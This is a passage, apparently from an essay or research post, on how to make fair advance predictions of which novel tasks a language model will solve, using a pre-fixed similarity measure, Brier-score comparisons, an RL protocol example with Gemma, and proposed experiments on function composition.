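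The boundary also depends on how one describes the cases, as with Shintani's zero-padded sums. Nearly every new sentence is outside if "inside" covers only what someone has already written, but hardly any task is outside if it also covers anything one could form by recombining existing texts. Neither definition can separate the tasks a model will do from those it won't.

### What a fair prediction would look like

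To make a fair prediction, the forecaster needs to fix a measure of similarity before running the test. For word problems, the measure could combine the number of operations, how often each one appeared in training, and whether that combination of operations appeared there. Someone else would then choose the new tasks, and the forecaster would give a probability of success for each. The tasks should include common and rare ones of equal difficulty, since rare tasks may be harder. Giving people the same tasks would help check this, because Cunningham claims that rarity hurts models more than people.

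The Brier score can show whether similarity improves a forecast of which tasks a model will solve. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks. A forecaster who knows only this overall rate would give every task a 60% chance and score 0.24, where lower is better. Another forecaster gives 50 familiar tasks a 90% chance and 50 unfamiliar ones a 30% chance. If the model solves 45 of the familiar tasks and 15 of the unfamiliar ones, this forecast scores 0.15, so similarity helped. If it solves 30 of each, the forecast scores 0.33, which is worse than using the overall rate. A forecast based on difficulty alone would be harder to beat than the overall rate.

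Qu's protocol comes close to this for RL. Before training begins, it measures the parts and the complete solutions, sets thresholds, and classifies the model. Gemma could sometimes solve six of the RL problems, so RL had something to reinforce, even though Gemma's score of zero on the held-out problems suggested otherwise. A prediction based on the RL problems would have been more likely to be right.

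Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can still invent new rules after the model's release, such as those of a new chess variant, and publish their forecasts before testing the model. They would need to explain the rules fully in the prompt and confirm that the model understands them, to rule out missing information as the cause of a failure.

Predictions made in advance could also help settle the dispute over f(g(x)). If the model's skill at f is brittle on the outputs of g, training it on f alone with those outputs should fix its failures on the combination. If the model lacks a general skill of combining functions, that training should help little, but training on other pairs of functions should help. A developer could train one copy of the model each way, with the same number of examples, and test both on pairs absent from both training sets.
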